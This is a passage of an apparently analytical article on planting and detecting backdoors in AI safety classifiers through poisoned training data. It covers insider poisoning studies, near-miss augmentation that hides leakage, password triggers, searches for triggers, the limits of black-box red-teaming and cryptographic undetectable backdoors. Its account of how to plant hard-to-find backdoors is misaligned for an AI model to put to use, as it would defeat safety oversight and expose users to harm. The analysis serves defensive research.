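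They describe the larger number as making discovery "slightly more likely", which seems too mild. The chance that 100 random examples from the largest training set include at least one with a wrong label rises from about 9% to about 54%. The chance that they include any of the 512 altered examples is about 79%. Someone skimming the sample may still miss these examples, but an insider who adds near-misses loses much of the protection from discovery that the smaller number gave.

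The wrong passwords also did not include near matches to the real one, which a random guess would very rarely produce. Bowers and colleagues suspected that near matches would make the backdoor harder to install. The classifier may therefore accept passwords that are almost right, but a tester guessing at random would almost never type one.

Yang and colleagues had used the same idea in 2021 and called it negative data augmentation. They inserted incomplete sets of trigger words into normal examples and left the labels unchanged. The average false triggered rate fell to between 4% and 10%, close to a clean model's ordinary error rate on the film reviews, while the full trigger still worked more than 95% of the time. The augmentation may not account for all of these results, because at this stage they also trained only the model's internal representations of the trigger words.

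They added incomplete triggers to examples of both classes, and warned that the fragments would otherwise become the trigger of a new backdoor. In the classifier study, Bowers and colleagues added altered triggers only to harmful requests. Their classifiers may therefore have learned that an altered trigger is a sign of harm, and might flag a harmless question that contains one. The false positive rate would not reveal this, because the team calculated it on material such as ordinary chat messages and medical exam questions. If the classifiers did learn this, some of the recovered robustness comes from a general tendency to flag trigger-like text, which a red-teamer would probably mistake for good security.

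### Prompt injections in the training data

The second way to remove the leakage is to add prompt injections to 1% of the training examples in each class, about 330 examples in the largest set, and label those examples correctly. This requires no extra poisoned examples. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the injection templates for training and Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the ones for testing, so that the classifier would not simply recognise the test templates from training.

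Injections now appeared equally often with both labels, so their presence did not indicate whether a request was harmful, and the classifier had to learn to ignore them and classify the request inside. In the sketch, this again pushes a towards zero. The attack success rate on the templates fell, often to the level of the unpoisoned classifiers with the full training set. This effect was also unreliable. It may have been less complete with the smaller set because that set contained half as many injections, but with three runs per setting, the difference could also be chance.

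Near-misses made the backdoor much harder to install, but ordinary injections did not, probably because ordinary injections resemble the trigger only in a general way. The classifier can learn to ignore them and still respond to the trigger's distinctive wording. Near-misses include that wording, so only the password distinguishes them from the trigger. If this is right, a backdoor installed alongside ordinary injections may be less exact than one installed with near-misses, and the trigger's wording might activate it even with a wrong password. Tests with the injection templates could not have revealed this, because none of the templates contains that wording.

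The developer has good reason to include injections in the training set, since attackers will use them, and Bowers and colleagues consider it plausible that a real constitutional classifier's training set would contain some before anyone poisoned it. If so, the experiments without injections, which produced the clear leakage, are less realistic than those with them. If the company had not included injections, an attacker working there could also add them openly, as correctly labelled data that improves the classifier.

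A developer who notices the leakage could easily hide it by accident. The obvious repair for a classifier that is weak against injections is to retrain it with correctly labelled injections added to the training data. If the poisoned examples are still in the dataset, the new classifier will also have the backdoor, often with little or no sign of it. Nobody has tested this sequence, but each step follows from results in the study.

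Lelle's second trigger offers some independent support. It was a claim of special authorisation, much more like the one Bowers and colleagues used, and with 25 poisoned examples it worked 79% of the time on average. It still worked after small changes to its verb or ending. But the effect did not spread to any other category of text that Lelle tried, including other claims of authority. Lelle's classifier was trained to detect prompt injections, so its training data contained many correctly labelled ones. That may be why the effect was so narrow, although the model, the data and the amount of poison also differed between the two studies.

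All this depends on a trigger that resembles a prompt injection. Bowers and colleagues say that adding injections would probably not preserve robustness in the same way if the trigger looked less like an injection. The leakage from a nonsense phrase would presumably affect other nonsense phrases more than injections, and few collections of adversarial requests contain many nonsense phrases. An attacker with such a trigger might not need to hide the leakage, but there are no results for a constitutional classifier to confirm this.

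### The test on Anthropic's own data

Bowers and colleagues repeated part of the work on Claude Haiku 4.5, using an internal Anthropic dataset for constitutional classifiers. They trained one classifier without poisoned examples, one with 32 and one with 128, and gave each poisoned classifier an equal number of near-misses. They put the trigger at the start of 100 harmful requests of a different kind from the training data. The classifier trained on 32 poisoned examples let 67 of these requests through, and the one trained on 128 let all 100 through.

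Attack success rates did not rise much for either poisoned classifier on two internal collections of jailbreaks, one easy and one hard. Bowers and colleagues conclude that the company in their hypothetical scenario would have deployed both classifiers.

This experiment is the most realistic in the study, but its evidence is the most limited. The team ran training only once for each amount of poison, so nobody knows how much the results would vary between runs. The figure of 67 in particular could be quite different in another run, because backdoor installation was erratic near the threshold in the agent experiments described earlier. Classifiers without poison also sometimes miss attacks in the easy set, so a small rise in misses would not have looked suspicious. This variation weakens the evidence that robustness is unchanged, but it would also help a real attacker, because a company that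 trains a classifier once cannot distinguish a small loss of robustness from chance.

The experiment also cannot show that the near-misses preserved robustness, because it did not include a classifier poisoned without them. Anthropic's published method already rewrites training examples in the style of known attacks. If the internal dataset contained such examples, they might have prevented the leakage without any near-misses. Bowers and colleagues describe the easy and hard sets only by attack strength, so it is also unclear how many of the attacks resembled the trigger. In the Qwen experiments, robustness fell only on attacks that resembled it.

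The backdoor needed at most 128 examples here, compared with 256 in the Qwen classifier with near-misses. This is most likely because the near-misses here were easier. Most of them left out the password, whereas most of those for Qwen had a wrong one. To distinguish a trigger with a password from one without, a classifier only has to check whether a password is present, so it doesn't need to learn the password itself.

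If the Haiku classifier did learn this shortcut, any password might activate its backdoor. That would matter a great deal to testers, because someone who guessed the form of the trigger could use it without knowing the secret part. Bowers and colleagues did not report a test with wrong passwords, so this remains a guess. Other differences could also explain the lower number. Haiku 4.5 is a different model with different training data, and the team used a fixed threshold of 0.5 for it instead of calibrating to a false positive rate of 1%. Also, 256 examples were enough for Qwen, but fewer might have worked.

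### Measuring how exact a backdoor is

A more direct way to measure leakage is to alter the trigger and see whether it still works. Souly and colleagues did this for their language models. They define near-trigger accuracy as the share of inputs with a similar-looking but different trigger on which the model does not show the planted behaviour. A score of 100% means that the backdoor responded to none of the altered triggers in the test. Yang and colleagues' false triggered rate is the counterpart of this measure, but it uses pieces of the real trigger.

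Souly and colleagues trained Llama models to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, and near-trigger accuracy stayed high at every amount of clean data they tried. One model, which they examined more closely, complied with 96% of harmful requests with the trigger, 7% of those with a similar trigger, and none of those with no trigger. They had not added near-misses to the training data. The trigger was three invented words, which may have helped because the model was unlikely to interpret them as an instruction, so other ordinary language would not have the same effect.

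Accuracy on inputs without a trigger and near-trigger accuracy are both useful because a model can look perfect on the first measure and still respond to altered versions of the trigger. In the Pythia models that Souly and colleagues trained to switch to German, poisoning somewhat reduced near-trigger accuracy but did not change accuracy on inputs without a trigger, so a developer who tested only normal inputs would have missed the effect.

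When Souly and colleagues continued training one of the Pythia models on clean text, near-trigger accuracy quickly returned to almost 100%, while the backdoor faded slowly. They note that this favours an attacker who poisons the data early, because later training makes the backdoor harder to detect. The result also complicates the idea of finishing a classifier's training on data that no insider could reach. Enough clean training may remove the backdoor, but a shorter clean stage might first remove its leakage to near-triggers, leaving a backdoor that responds more exactly to its trigger. Language switching in a pretrained model is very different from a safety classifier's single label, so a company that wanted to rely on a clean final stage would have to measure both effects on a classifier it had poisoned itself.

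## Whether testers can find the trigger by trying inputs

A tester who typed the trigger would expose the backdoor whether or not it leaked. Blind guessing will not find a trigger that contains a long random password. Published searches have succeeded mostly when the trigger was short or the searchers had help that outside testers would not get.

### The odds of guessing blindly

Suppose an attacker picks a secret at random from K equally likely possibilities, and the classifier behaves exactly like an unpoisoned one on every input without the secret. A wrong guess gets the same response it would get from an unpoisoned classifier, so the tester learns only that the guess was wrong. The best strategy is to try a different possibility each time, so the probability of finding the secret within q guesses is at most q/K.

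The trigger that Bowers and colleagues used contained a password of 20 random letters and digits. Each character has 62 possible values if capitals are counted separately, so K is 62^20, or about 7 × 10^35. A billion guesses would have about a 1.4 × 10^−27 chance of finding the password. At a billion guesses a second, the search would take about 10^19 years on average.

Even this calculation understates the difficulty, because it assumes that the tester already knows the wording around the password, its length and where to put it. The tester must also attach every guess to a harmful request that the classifier would normally flag, because the classifier would pass a harmless question with or without the password.

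The bound holds only if exactly one string works. If M of the K strings activate the backdoor, the probability that q random guesses succeed is at most about qM/K. Suppose the classifier accepted any password with the right character in at least ten of the 20 positions. About one random password in five trillion would qualify, and a billion guesses would have about a 1 in 5,000 chance of finding one, so even this much tolerance for errors would help a blind guesser little.

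If the classifier instead ignored the password and responded only to the instruction preceding it, M would equal K, and the tester would only need to write an instruction of the right kind, which red-teamers do all the time. Bowers and colleagues do not report how much of the trigger their classifiers needed.

### Partial and guessable triggers

Language models often respond to part of a trigger. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) of Microsoft trained models to produce a fixed hostile sentence after a five-token trigger. They then tested random subsets of the trigger's tokens, 100 of each size, on new prompts. In the smallest model, a Gemma 3 with 270 million parameters, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time, and one punctuation mark alone was enough. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also responded often to fragments, especially those of three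 or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini was harder to activate with them. The team saw no clear pattern by model size or fine-tuning method, so a developer cannot tell in advance how much of the trigger a backdoor will need.

Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that a scanner does not need to find the exact trigger, since a partial one is often enough to reveal that someone has tampered with the model. This can make the search much smaller. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10^23 five-token strings but only 50,000 single tokens.

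Part of a trigger can have a much weaker effect than the whole. In an experiment on film reviews, *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) found that a three-word trigger worked 99% of the time, but one of its words alone worked only 21% of the time. Keeping more of a trigger's words generally made it work more often. Still, a word that flipped 21% of labels would probably stand out to a tester who tried it on a hundred inputs, because most words flip very few.

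The attacker may also choose a secret that is easy to guess. The bound assumes a random draw, but people who invent a phrase tend to pick something short or meaningful. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* reports success above 94% in every configuration, including those with a one-word trigger, though the researchers preferred two or three words to limit accidental activations. A careful insider can easily choose a trigger that is much harder to guess. Five words drawn at random from a list of 10,000 give 10^20 possibilities, and the trigger need not be memorable if the insider can write it down.

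### Verdicts and scores

Testers with verdict-only access see only whether the classifier flagged an input, which is roughly the access Anthropic's outside testers had. Testers with score access also see the number that the classifier compares with its threshold. Both fit the definition of black-box access in *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences. But a score can show testers that their guesses are getting closer to the trigger, which a verdict usually can't do.

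In the best case for the tester, the score falls a little with every correct character. The tester can then try all 62 characters in the first position, keep the one that lowers the score and move on to the next position. This finds a 20-character password in at most 1,240 guesses. If the score moved only when a block of four characters was right, each block would take up to 14.8 million guesses and all five up to 74 million, which is feasible for a developer who can run the classifier freely. If the score moved only when the whole password was right, seeing the score would not help the tester find it.

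How much score access helps therefore depends on how gradually the backdoor switches on. Near-misses make it switch on more abruptly because they keep the scores of altered triggers high. Most of the near-misses for Qwen had passwords ten character edits away from the real one, so the score might still fall for closer guesses, if a tester ever made one.

A tester who sees only verdicts can sometimes roughly estimate the score. If a guess lowers the score slightly, a harmful request just above the threshold will now pass, but one far above it will still be blocked. The tester can therefore try each guess on harmful requests that are harder or easier for the classifier to recognise and note which ones pass. This takes many more attempts and works only if the guess has some effect on the score.

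Bowers and colleagues suggest that someone could find backdoors by giving a language model the classifier's probabilities and letting it guess the trigger repeatedly. They did not try this, and nobody appears to have published such a test on a constitutional classifier. The closest attempt is *BadLLM-TG* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which appeared a month before their study and used Llama-3.3-70B to guess the triggers of backdoored BERT classifiers. In each round, the language model inserted a suspected trigger into clean examples and used the change in the classifier's output to revise its guess. In the paper's worked example, adding the right two letters to a film review moved the classifier's scores for the two labels from 2.5 and −2.9 to −2.7 and 3.0.

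The feedback helped. The team tested each guess by retraining the classifier on correctly labeled examples containing the guessed trigger, then measuring how much of the backdoor remained. On a hate-speech dataset, retraining reduced the success rate of a sentence-length trigger from 100% to 8%. The rate fell only to 66% when the guesses were made without the classifier's feedback, and it stayed at 100% without repeated rounds of guessing.

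However, the language model had a large advantage. The team first showed it samples from the poisoned training set, in which 20% of the examples carried the trigger, so it could look for odd features they shared. An outside tester has no such samples. Without them, the language model has nothing to refine until a guess changes the score, so it has to guess what an attacker might write. It might well guess an instruction not to flag a request, but it is no more likely than anyone else to guess 20 random characters, unless partly correct passwords lower the score.

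Finding the trigger would be much easier with examples of it. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* shows that a defender with access to the model can reconstruct the rule behind a trigger from as many labelled trigger examples as the attacker used. But according to the paper, access to the model does not supply those examples, and an attacker can make them hard to obtain by using a rare trigger. A company might collect some from its logs after an attack, but a red-teamer working before release has none.

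Two other black-box methods from August 2026 do not fill this gap. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) feeds a model's answers back to it as new prompts, in the hope that the conversation will reach the trigger. This does not work on a classifier that returns only a label or a score, because the tester has no text to feed back. *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (2026) covers language models used as classifiers, and considers asking them for a short reason along with the label. The defender uses the answers to decide which predictions need review. This might catch an attacker using a trigger, but it does not search for the trigger beforehand.

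### The 2024 competition

Researchers have also organised contests to find triggers planted in language models. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, recounts that in one such contest, the Trojan Detection Challenge, gradient-based search on Pythia models recovered about 16% of the planted triggers. Drawing sentences at random did about as well.

A 2024 competition was closer to the safety classifier problem because its triggers switched off a safeguard. In *Competition Report*, Rando, Croce and colleagues (2024) describe training five copies of Llama 2, each with seven billion parameters, to refuse harmful requests. They poisoned 25% of the training data with a different trigger for each copy. For each model, entrants had to find a string of 5 to 15 tokens that would make the model's answers as harmful as possible when added to any question. The vocabulary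 had about 32,000 tokens, so there were more than 3 × 10^22 possible strings of five tokens alone.

The entrants had the weights of all five models, the training questions and answers without the triggers, and a separate model that scored how harmful an answer was. A month before the deadline, the organisers told them that no trigger contained a space and that some were readable English. Twelve teams submitted valid entries. One, Krystof Mitka, found one trigger exactly and another except for its final exclamation mark. The last two teams on the leaderboard did about as well as adding no string would have.

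The two best teams made the search manageable by comparing the models. Training had changed the internal representations of each trigger's tokens much more than those of most other tokens. Since all five models came from the same base, these tokens stood out when the teams compared one model with the others. The winning team, TML, used this comparison to reduce the vocabulary to between 33 and 62 candidate tokens for four of the models. That leaves about 40 million to 900 million five-token strings, which a guided search can handle. For one model, Mitka found only four pieces of a phrase this way and guessed the missing ones because they completed an English expression.

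Someone testing a single classifier through an API couldn't do any of this. Rando and colleagues acknowledge that defenders are unlikely to have several matching models trained on different poisoned data, and they call for methods that work without them. Mitka's way of completing the phrase would also have failed if the trigger had been a random password, because a random password does not become more plausible as it nears completion.

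For one of the models in the competition, TML also found a string that produced more harmful answers than the planted trigger did, although the two shared no tokens. The team could not have determined from the harm score alone whether it had found a backdoor or an ordinary weakness.

### ToxScreen

*ToxScreen*, released in July 2026, is the largest test of trigger search so far. It consists of about 800 backdoored models, built from six open-weight models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. When the trigger is present, some comply with harmful requests and others express negative sentiment, either in general or about one named person. The rest are safety classifiers. For most of the models, 10% of the training examples were poisoned, about a hundred times the share that was enough to plant a backdoor in the classifier study's largest training set.

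The searcher in this benchmark has the model's weights and knows what kind of misbehaviour to look for, but has neither the training data nor an unpoisoned copy of the model. The most successful method hardly used these advantages. The team took about 24,000 random tokens from the model's vocabulary, added the planted trigger, and inserted each candidate into about 150 test prompts. They ranked the candidates by how often the misbehaviour followed. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17. For a classifier, this method needs only the classifier's verdicts, but about 3.6 million of them.

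Gradient-based search never recovered the trigger. The best-known method of this kind, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, uses the model's gradients to choose which tokens in a short string to replace, and keeps the replacements that make the unwanted behaviour more likely. In ToxScreen it found generic jailbreaks, a result similar to TML's. Many strings can cause unwanted behaviour, and a search that selects only for that behaviour does not favour the planted trigger. A developer who fixed the jailbreaks it found might believe the problem was solved while the backdoor was still in place.

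In three of the safety classifiers, based on Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.3-70B, the trigger made the classifier label between 83% and 100% of harmful prompts "safe", and the matching unpoisoned models showed no comparable outlier. In the OLMo-3-7B classifier, so many other tokens were effective that the trigger ranked 23rd. The backdoor mostly failed in the Llama-3.1-8B classifier, working only 2 to 15% of the time, so there was little for testers to find.

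On the Qwen3-4B classifier, 97% of random tokens also flipped the label, so the trigger's first-place ranking meant very little, and counting first places makes the search look better than it was. The benchmark also reports a backdoored Qwen3-4B classifier that missed only 1% of harmful prompts when nothing was added. The classifier may have learned to respond to almost any added token, which could happen if its training data never contained a harmful prompt with something other than the trigger added. Such a backdoor would be useless to an insider, because red-teamers would get past the classifier within minutes without knowing there was a trigger.

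The same problem affected models trained to stop refusing. On one version of Llama-3.1-8B, the median random token made the model comply with 53% of harmful prompts. On Qwen3-4B, the trigger ranked 345th, which is still in the top 1.5% of the pool. A sweep can therefore produce a useful shortlist, but it is hard to tell which entry, if any, someone planted.

The team tried to separate triggers from jailbreaks with a measurement of curvature. On a prompt that a model refuses, its internal signal for refusal depends strongly on certain weights, and this dependence changes sharply with the input. The team found that planted triggers tend to weaken the link, as if the model were going around its refusal mechanism, while ordinary jailbreaks mostly leave it intact. They call the strength of the link σ₁ and calculate

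ρ(c) = σ₁ with candidate c / σ₁ without it

A filter that kept only candidates with a ρ of at most 0.80 and a success rate of at least 30% removed most jailbreaks and almost no planted triggers. In a companion post, Hughes, Xing and colleagues report that a scan combining curvature with the refusal signal recovered the trigger 42% of the time, versus 0% for gradient-based search.

The filter needs the weights, so black-box red-teamers could not use it. The team describes how to calculate the measure for refusal, sentiment and attitudes to a named person, but not for the safety classifiers. A similar measure might work for a constitutional classifier, which has an internal signal for harmful content, but this needs testing.

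Backdoors with a broader trigger were easier to activate by accident. The team trained one version of Llama-3.1-8B to respond to various ways of referring to one US president. The names of two other presidents, which had not appeared as triggers in training, activated the backdoor up to 97% of the time. A tester could find such a backdoor by trying one example from each of many categories, which takes far fewer guesses than trying every name.

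Some models also had side effects that were visible without any trigger. On three of four general benchmarks, accuracy stayed within about 2.5 percentage points of a matching model trained without poisoned data. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, accuracy shifted by up to ten points. Training models to stop refusing lowered their TruthfulQA scores, while training them to express negative sentiment raised them. The team suggests an odd score could warn a developer of tampering, and Hughes and colleagues write that it is "easy to tell that something about these models is 'weird'".

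This is weaker evidence about constitutional classifiers. The published comparison leaves out the safety classifiers, and a model fine-tuned only to label requests may do badly on TruthfulQA for reasons unrelated to poisoning. The team also measured each shift against an unpoisoned copy, which their searcher does not have. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that their backdoors are crude and often damage the model so much that no company would release it. An insider who used a few dozen examples and checked the result would probably cause a smaller shift.

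### From one token to many

The searcher in ToxScreen's sweep knew what misbehaviour to look for and where in the prompt the trigger belonged, and the pool of candidates included the trigger. A real search might lack these advantages.

Knowing what the misbehaviour looks like gives no real advantage in testing a safety classifier, because every tester knows that a harmful request should not pass. Knowing the trigger's position may not matter much either. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) treats the trigger's wording, length and position as unknowns to search for, then drops position because it had a negligible effect on whether the backdoor worked. A tester could therefore put every guess at the start. This might fail if the backdoor's near-misses included the right trigger in the wrong place, but Bowers and colleagues did not use any of that kind.

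Having the trigger in the pool is a much larger advantage. Qwen2.5, for example, has a vocabulary of 151,665 tokens, so a random pool of 24,000 would contain a given one-token trigger only about 16% of the time. A developer can instead test the whole vocabulary, which takes about 23 million classifications at 150 prompts per token. Some triggers, including the presidents' names, are longer than one token, so a pool of single tokens would never have contained them in full if the team had not added them. The search might still have succeeded if the model responded to part of the trigger.

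Each token added to the trigger makes the search much longer. Combining 24,000 tokens in pairs gives 576 million candidates, and testing each on 150 prompts takes about 86 billion classifications. If a developer's computers could handle 1,000 classifications a second, the one-token sweep would take an hour, the two-token sweep about 2.7 years and a three-token sweep about 66,000 years.

A searcher could try each candidate once, instead of on 150 prompts, and keep only those that got a harmful request through. That would cut the two-token sweep to about a week, but three tokens would still take more than 400 years at the same speed. More computers would help, but each further token multiplies the work by 24,000, so exhaustive search stops being practical at around three tokens. Outside testers would reach their limit much sooner. The campaign against Anthropic's 2026 system involved about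 198,000 attempts, enough to try each of the 24,000 single tokens about eight times.

A searcher needs a clue to find a longer trigger, such as a fragment that works or a score that falls as the guesses improve. The leakage in the classifier study might provide one to a tester who can see the scores. The tester could vary the wording of instructions aimed at the classifier and keep whatever lowered the score. But if the backdoor worked only with the password, the tester might reconstruct the whole instruction and still be missing the password's 20 random characters.

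A trigger can also be a style of slang or the presence of a particular person in the conversation, as in some of ToxScreen's models, and trying a list of tokens is a poor way to look for either. But testers might adopt a style or mention a person by chance, and so might ordinary users. An insider who wants sole use of the backdoor therefore has good reason to prefer a long random string. None of these searches recovered such a string without using the weights or the training data.

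## What a passed black-box test shows about integrity

When a classifier survives a red-teaming campaign, the company has learned something about its robustness. It may have learned almost nothing about its integrity. The argument for this has four premises:

1. A small number of poisoned examples is enough to install a backdoor.
2. The backdoor can leave the classifier's behaviour almost unchanged on inputs without the trigger.
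3. Testers who do not know the trigger are very unlikely to type it.
4. Companies decide whether to use a classifier mainly by testing its behaviour.

If all four hold for the same classifier, a company could deploy it with the backdoor in place. This possibility does not indicate how often anyone attempts such an attack.

The premise about numbers has the best support, because it held for both classifiers in the study and for chat models over a much wider range of dataset sizes. The premise about unchanged behaviour is less certain, because neither method of removing the leakage worked in every run. In describing its detection work, Microsoft writes that backdoored models "behave normally under almost all conditions", but that is a general remark about language models and doesn't show how a safety classifier would behave under months of skilled attack.

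The premise about guessing is close to certain if the password is long and random and the classifier accepts nothing else. The premise about deployment depends on company practice. Bowers and colleagues state that red-teaming is the main measure of whether a constitutional classifier is adequate. Four of the five work at Anthropic, so they should know how one company decides, but they offer no evidence about others. A company that also reviewed its whole dataset could reject the classifier even if it did very well against red-teamers.

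Each step of the argument is plausible, but the supporting results come from different classifiers, so it is also unclear whether the premises can all be true of the same one. The measures that reduced leakage either required more poisoned examples or left it unclear how closely an input had to match the trigger. Nobody has shown a constitutional classifier that was backdoored with few poisoned examples, has no measurable leakage and responds to exactly one trigger string. Nor has anyone published a test in which live red-teamers attacked a backdoored constitutional classifier.

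### What a pass does to the probability

Bayes' rule gives the effect of a test result on the probability that a classifier contains a backdoor. Let p be that probability before the test, b the chance that a backdoored classifier passes, and c the chance that a clean one does. After a pass, the probability is

P(backdoor | pass) = p·b / (p·b + (1 − p)·c)

The numbers that follow are invented, because nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose that 1% of classifiers contain a backdoor and that 90% of classifiers pass, whether backdoored or not. Then

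0.01 × 0.9 / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.9) = 0.01

The probability was 1% before the test and is 1% after it. The test may have been long, expensive and very good at finding jailbreaks, but it did not separate the two kinds of classifier. Now suppose that backdoors leak, and that testers notice the weakness often enough for only 30% of backdoored classifiers to pass. The probability after a pass is

0.01 × 0.3 / (0.01 × 0.3 + 0.99 × 0.9) ≈ 0.0034

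or about 0.34%. The pass has cut the risk to a third. The evidence comes entirely from the ratio of b to c, so a company that wants to know what its red-teaming shows about integrity needs to know how much more often backdoored classifiers fail.

Some backdoors may leak and others not. If half leak and pass the test 30% of the time, and the other half don't leak and pass 90% of the time, a single pass reduces the probability of a backdoor from 1% to about 0.67%. Three-quarters of that remaining probability belongs to backdoors that don't leak. Passing further independent campaigns would rule out most of the leaky ones but provide no evidence against the others, so the probability would never fall much below 0.5%.

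The company learns more from a failed test than from a passed one, though still not much. In the example where all backdoors leak, 70% of backdoored classifiers and 10% of clean ones fail. A failure raises the probability of a backdoor from 1% to about 6.6%, so most failures would still come from ordinary weaknesses.

A pass could even be slight evidence for a backdoor, because an insider's measures against leakage may also make the classifier more robust in general. If backdoored classifiers passed 95% of the time as a result, and clean ones 90%, a pass would raise the probability of a backdoor to a little above 1%. These numbers are also made up, but the way companies run these tests doesn't rule out such a case.

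Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, a single-author preprint, puts the same point in terms of how rare the trigger is. He considers a model that behaves exactly like a safe one except on trigger inputs, which make up a share ε of the inputs that testers draw. To hit a trigger with probability at least 1 − η, they need about

m ≥ ln(1/η) / ε

independent inputs. If the 198,000 or so attempts in Anthropic's 2026 campaign had been independent draws, they would have had a 95% chance of hitting any trigger present in at least one in 66,000 of the inputs that red-teamers write. This is enough to exclude a common phrase or a popular style of attack. A random 20-character password is rarer by about thirty orders of magnitude.

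Srivastava shows that if triggers are scattered at random among all inputs, they are, on average, as rare in real use as in testing, so the model's average risk stays tiny. The risk becomes large only when someone has privileged information that lets them produce a trigger at will, as an insider with the password does. Tests that estimate how often the classifier fails for a typical user, or even a typical attacker, don't account for this insider, who can make it fail every time.

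### A backdoor that outside testers cannot find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that a backdoor can be made practically impossible to detect from outside. In their example, a bank pays a firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank can check the classifier's accuracy on its own records, but the firm wants to keep a secret way of changing an application slightly so that the classifier approves it.

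In their definition, a backdoor consists of two algorithms. One trains the classifier and also produces a secret key. The other uses the key to turn any input into a nearby input that the classifier gets wrong. Whether the backdoor is undetectable depends on a comparison with classifiers from an honest training algorithm. A tester tries to tell the two kinds apart, and the tester's advantage is

|P(tester says "backdoored" for a backdoored classifier) − P(tester says "backdoored" for an honest one)|

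The backdoor is undetectable if this advantage is negligible for every efficient tester. "Efficient" means that the tester's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, a security parameter that roughly corresponds to the length of the key. "Negligible" means that the advantage shrinks faster than one divided by any power of n. The level of access then gives two versions:

- Under black-box undetectability, the tester can send inputs to the classifier and see its outputs.
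- Under white-box undetectability, the tester has the classifier's complete description, including every weight.

White-box undetectability is much harder for an attacker to achieve. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) points out that a tester with the full description can run every check an outside tester can, and many more.

Goldwasser and colleagues begin with a simple backdoor that uses a checksum. They divide the input's coordinates into n groups and pick a secret string of n random bits, one for each group. Each bit determines whether its group must have an odd or even number of positive values, and the backdoor activates only if every group meets its condition. Any given input does so with probability 2^(−n), but someone who knows the string can activate the backdoor on any input by changing at most n coordinates. A checksum with n =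 119 offers about the same protection as a random 20-character password.

The checksum has two weaknesses. Someone who inspects the network can see it, and someone who collects enough inputs that activate the backdoor can work out the secret string and reuse it. Digital signatures remove the second weakness. A signature scheme gives its owner a secret key for signing messages and a public key that anyone can use to check a signature. Without the secret key, nobody can efficiently produce a new valid signature, even after seeing many old ones.

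The backdoored classifier treats one part of each input as a message and another part as a signature of that message, and it checks whether the signature is valid. If it is, the classifier returns whatever answer the message specifies. If not, it returns the original classifier's answer. The two classifiers therefore differ only on inputs with a valid signature, and finding such an input without the key would mean forging a signature. If forgery is infeasible, a tester without the key cannot tell the classifiers apart by querying them.

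The proof assumes that secure signature schemes exist, which is true if there are one-way functions, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but much of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption. Given that assumption, the construction works for any classifier. Even someone with the weights can't produce an input that activates the backdoor. They may well notice that the network contains a signature checker, though, so the backdoor is undetectable only in the black-box sense.

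Goldwasser and colleagues study white-box undetectability in two simple kinds of network, each with one hidden layer of random weights. The attacker trains the network honestly on the client's data and alters only the random numbers. For one kind, based on random Fourier features, they prove that telling the altered numbers from unaltered ones is as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Encryption designed to resist quantum computers is also based on these problems. A client who checked every step of the training would still miss the backdoor unless they also checked where the random numbers came from.

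This second construction is less secure once someone uses it. The attacker activates the backdoor by adding the same key to any input, so anyone who compares one activated input with the original can activate the backdoor too. The key may also give the attacker little extra power. According to *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026), someone without the key can efficiently find adversarial inputs to such a network that are at least as strong as the ones the key provides.

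### What a poisoner cannot copy

These proofs concern an attacker who trains the classifier and hands over the finished network. The insider in the classifier study can only add examples to a dataset. What the network learns from those examples depends on the company's training run, and the insider has no proof that the network will learn the exact trigger.

A poisoner cannot simply choose a digital signature as the trigger. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* argues that poisoning can install only what a network can learn from examples. A signature scheme would be useless if anyone could learn to recognise its valid signatures from a few hundred examples without the public key. A fixed password is much easier to learn, but it lacks a signature's protection against reuse.

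The white-box guarantee is even harder for a poisoner to achieve. In that setting, Goldwasser and colleagues give the tester both the network and the training data, which contains the poisoner's wrong labels. They also remark that data-poisoning attacks would probably be detectable, because earlier researchers had found statistical traces of poisoned examples inside trained networks. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) make the same observation in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* and attribute it to the poisoner having only indirect influence on the model.

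An attacker who builds the network can also make a backdoor persist through further training. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rebuild any network so that further gradient descent leaves it unchanged. The rebuilt network runs three copies side by side and takes a majority vote, so a small change to any one weight never alters the output and the gradient is always zero. A poisoner can't protect a backdoor this way, and in the language-model experiments described earlier, further training on clean data gradually weakened the backdoors.

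The black-box result is relevant to the classifier study despite the difference in methods. If a poisoner trained a classifier whose backdoor responded only to one random password, outside testers would face the same situation as with the checksum, and the guessing bound would protect the backdoor from discovery without any assumption about cryptography. But a poisoner has no guarantee that training will produce such a classifier. The proofs therefore establish that no black-box procedure can certify integrity against every possible attacker, while experiments are needed to determine how close a real poisoner can come to this ideal backdoor.

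Later theoretical work has extended white-box undetectability to more realistic networks, but in each result the attacker controls something other than the dataset. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the developer obfuscates every model before release. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but nobody can understand its code. If one-way functions and an ideal form of obfuscation called indistinguishability obfuscation both exist, an attacker can hide a backdoor in the rewritten network. Nobody can detect the backdoor, even with the full network, and seeing it used does not help anyone else use it.

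They describe their constructions as purely theoretical. Such obfuscation is far too slow for practical use, and Bogdanov and colleagues point out that even the honest models in the comparison must contain obfuscated circuits. A company that trains its own safety classifier has little reason to make it unreadable to its own staff.

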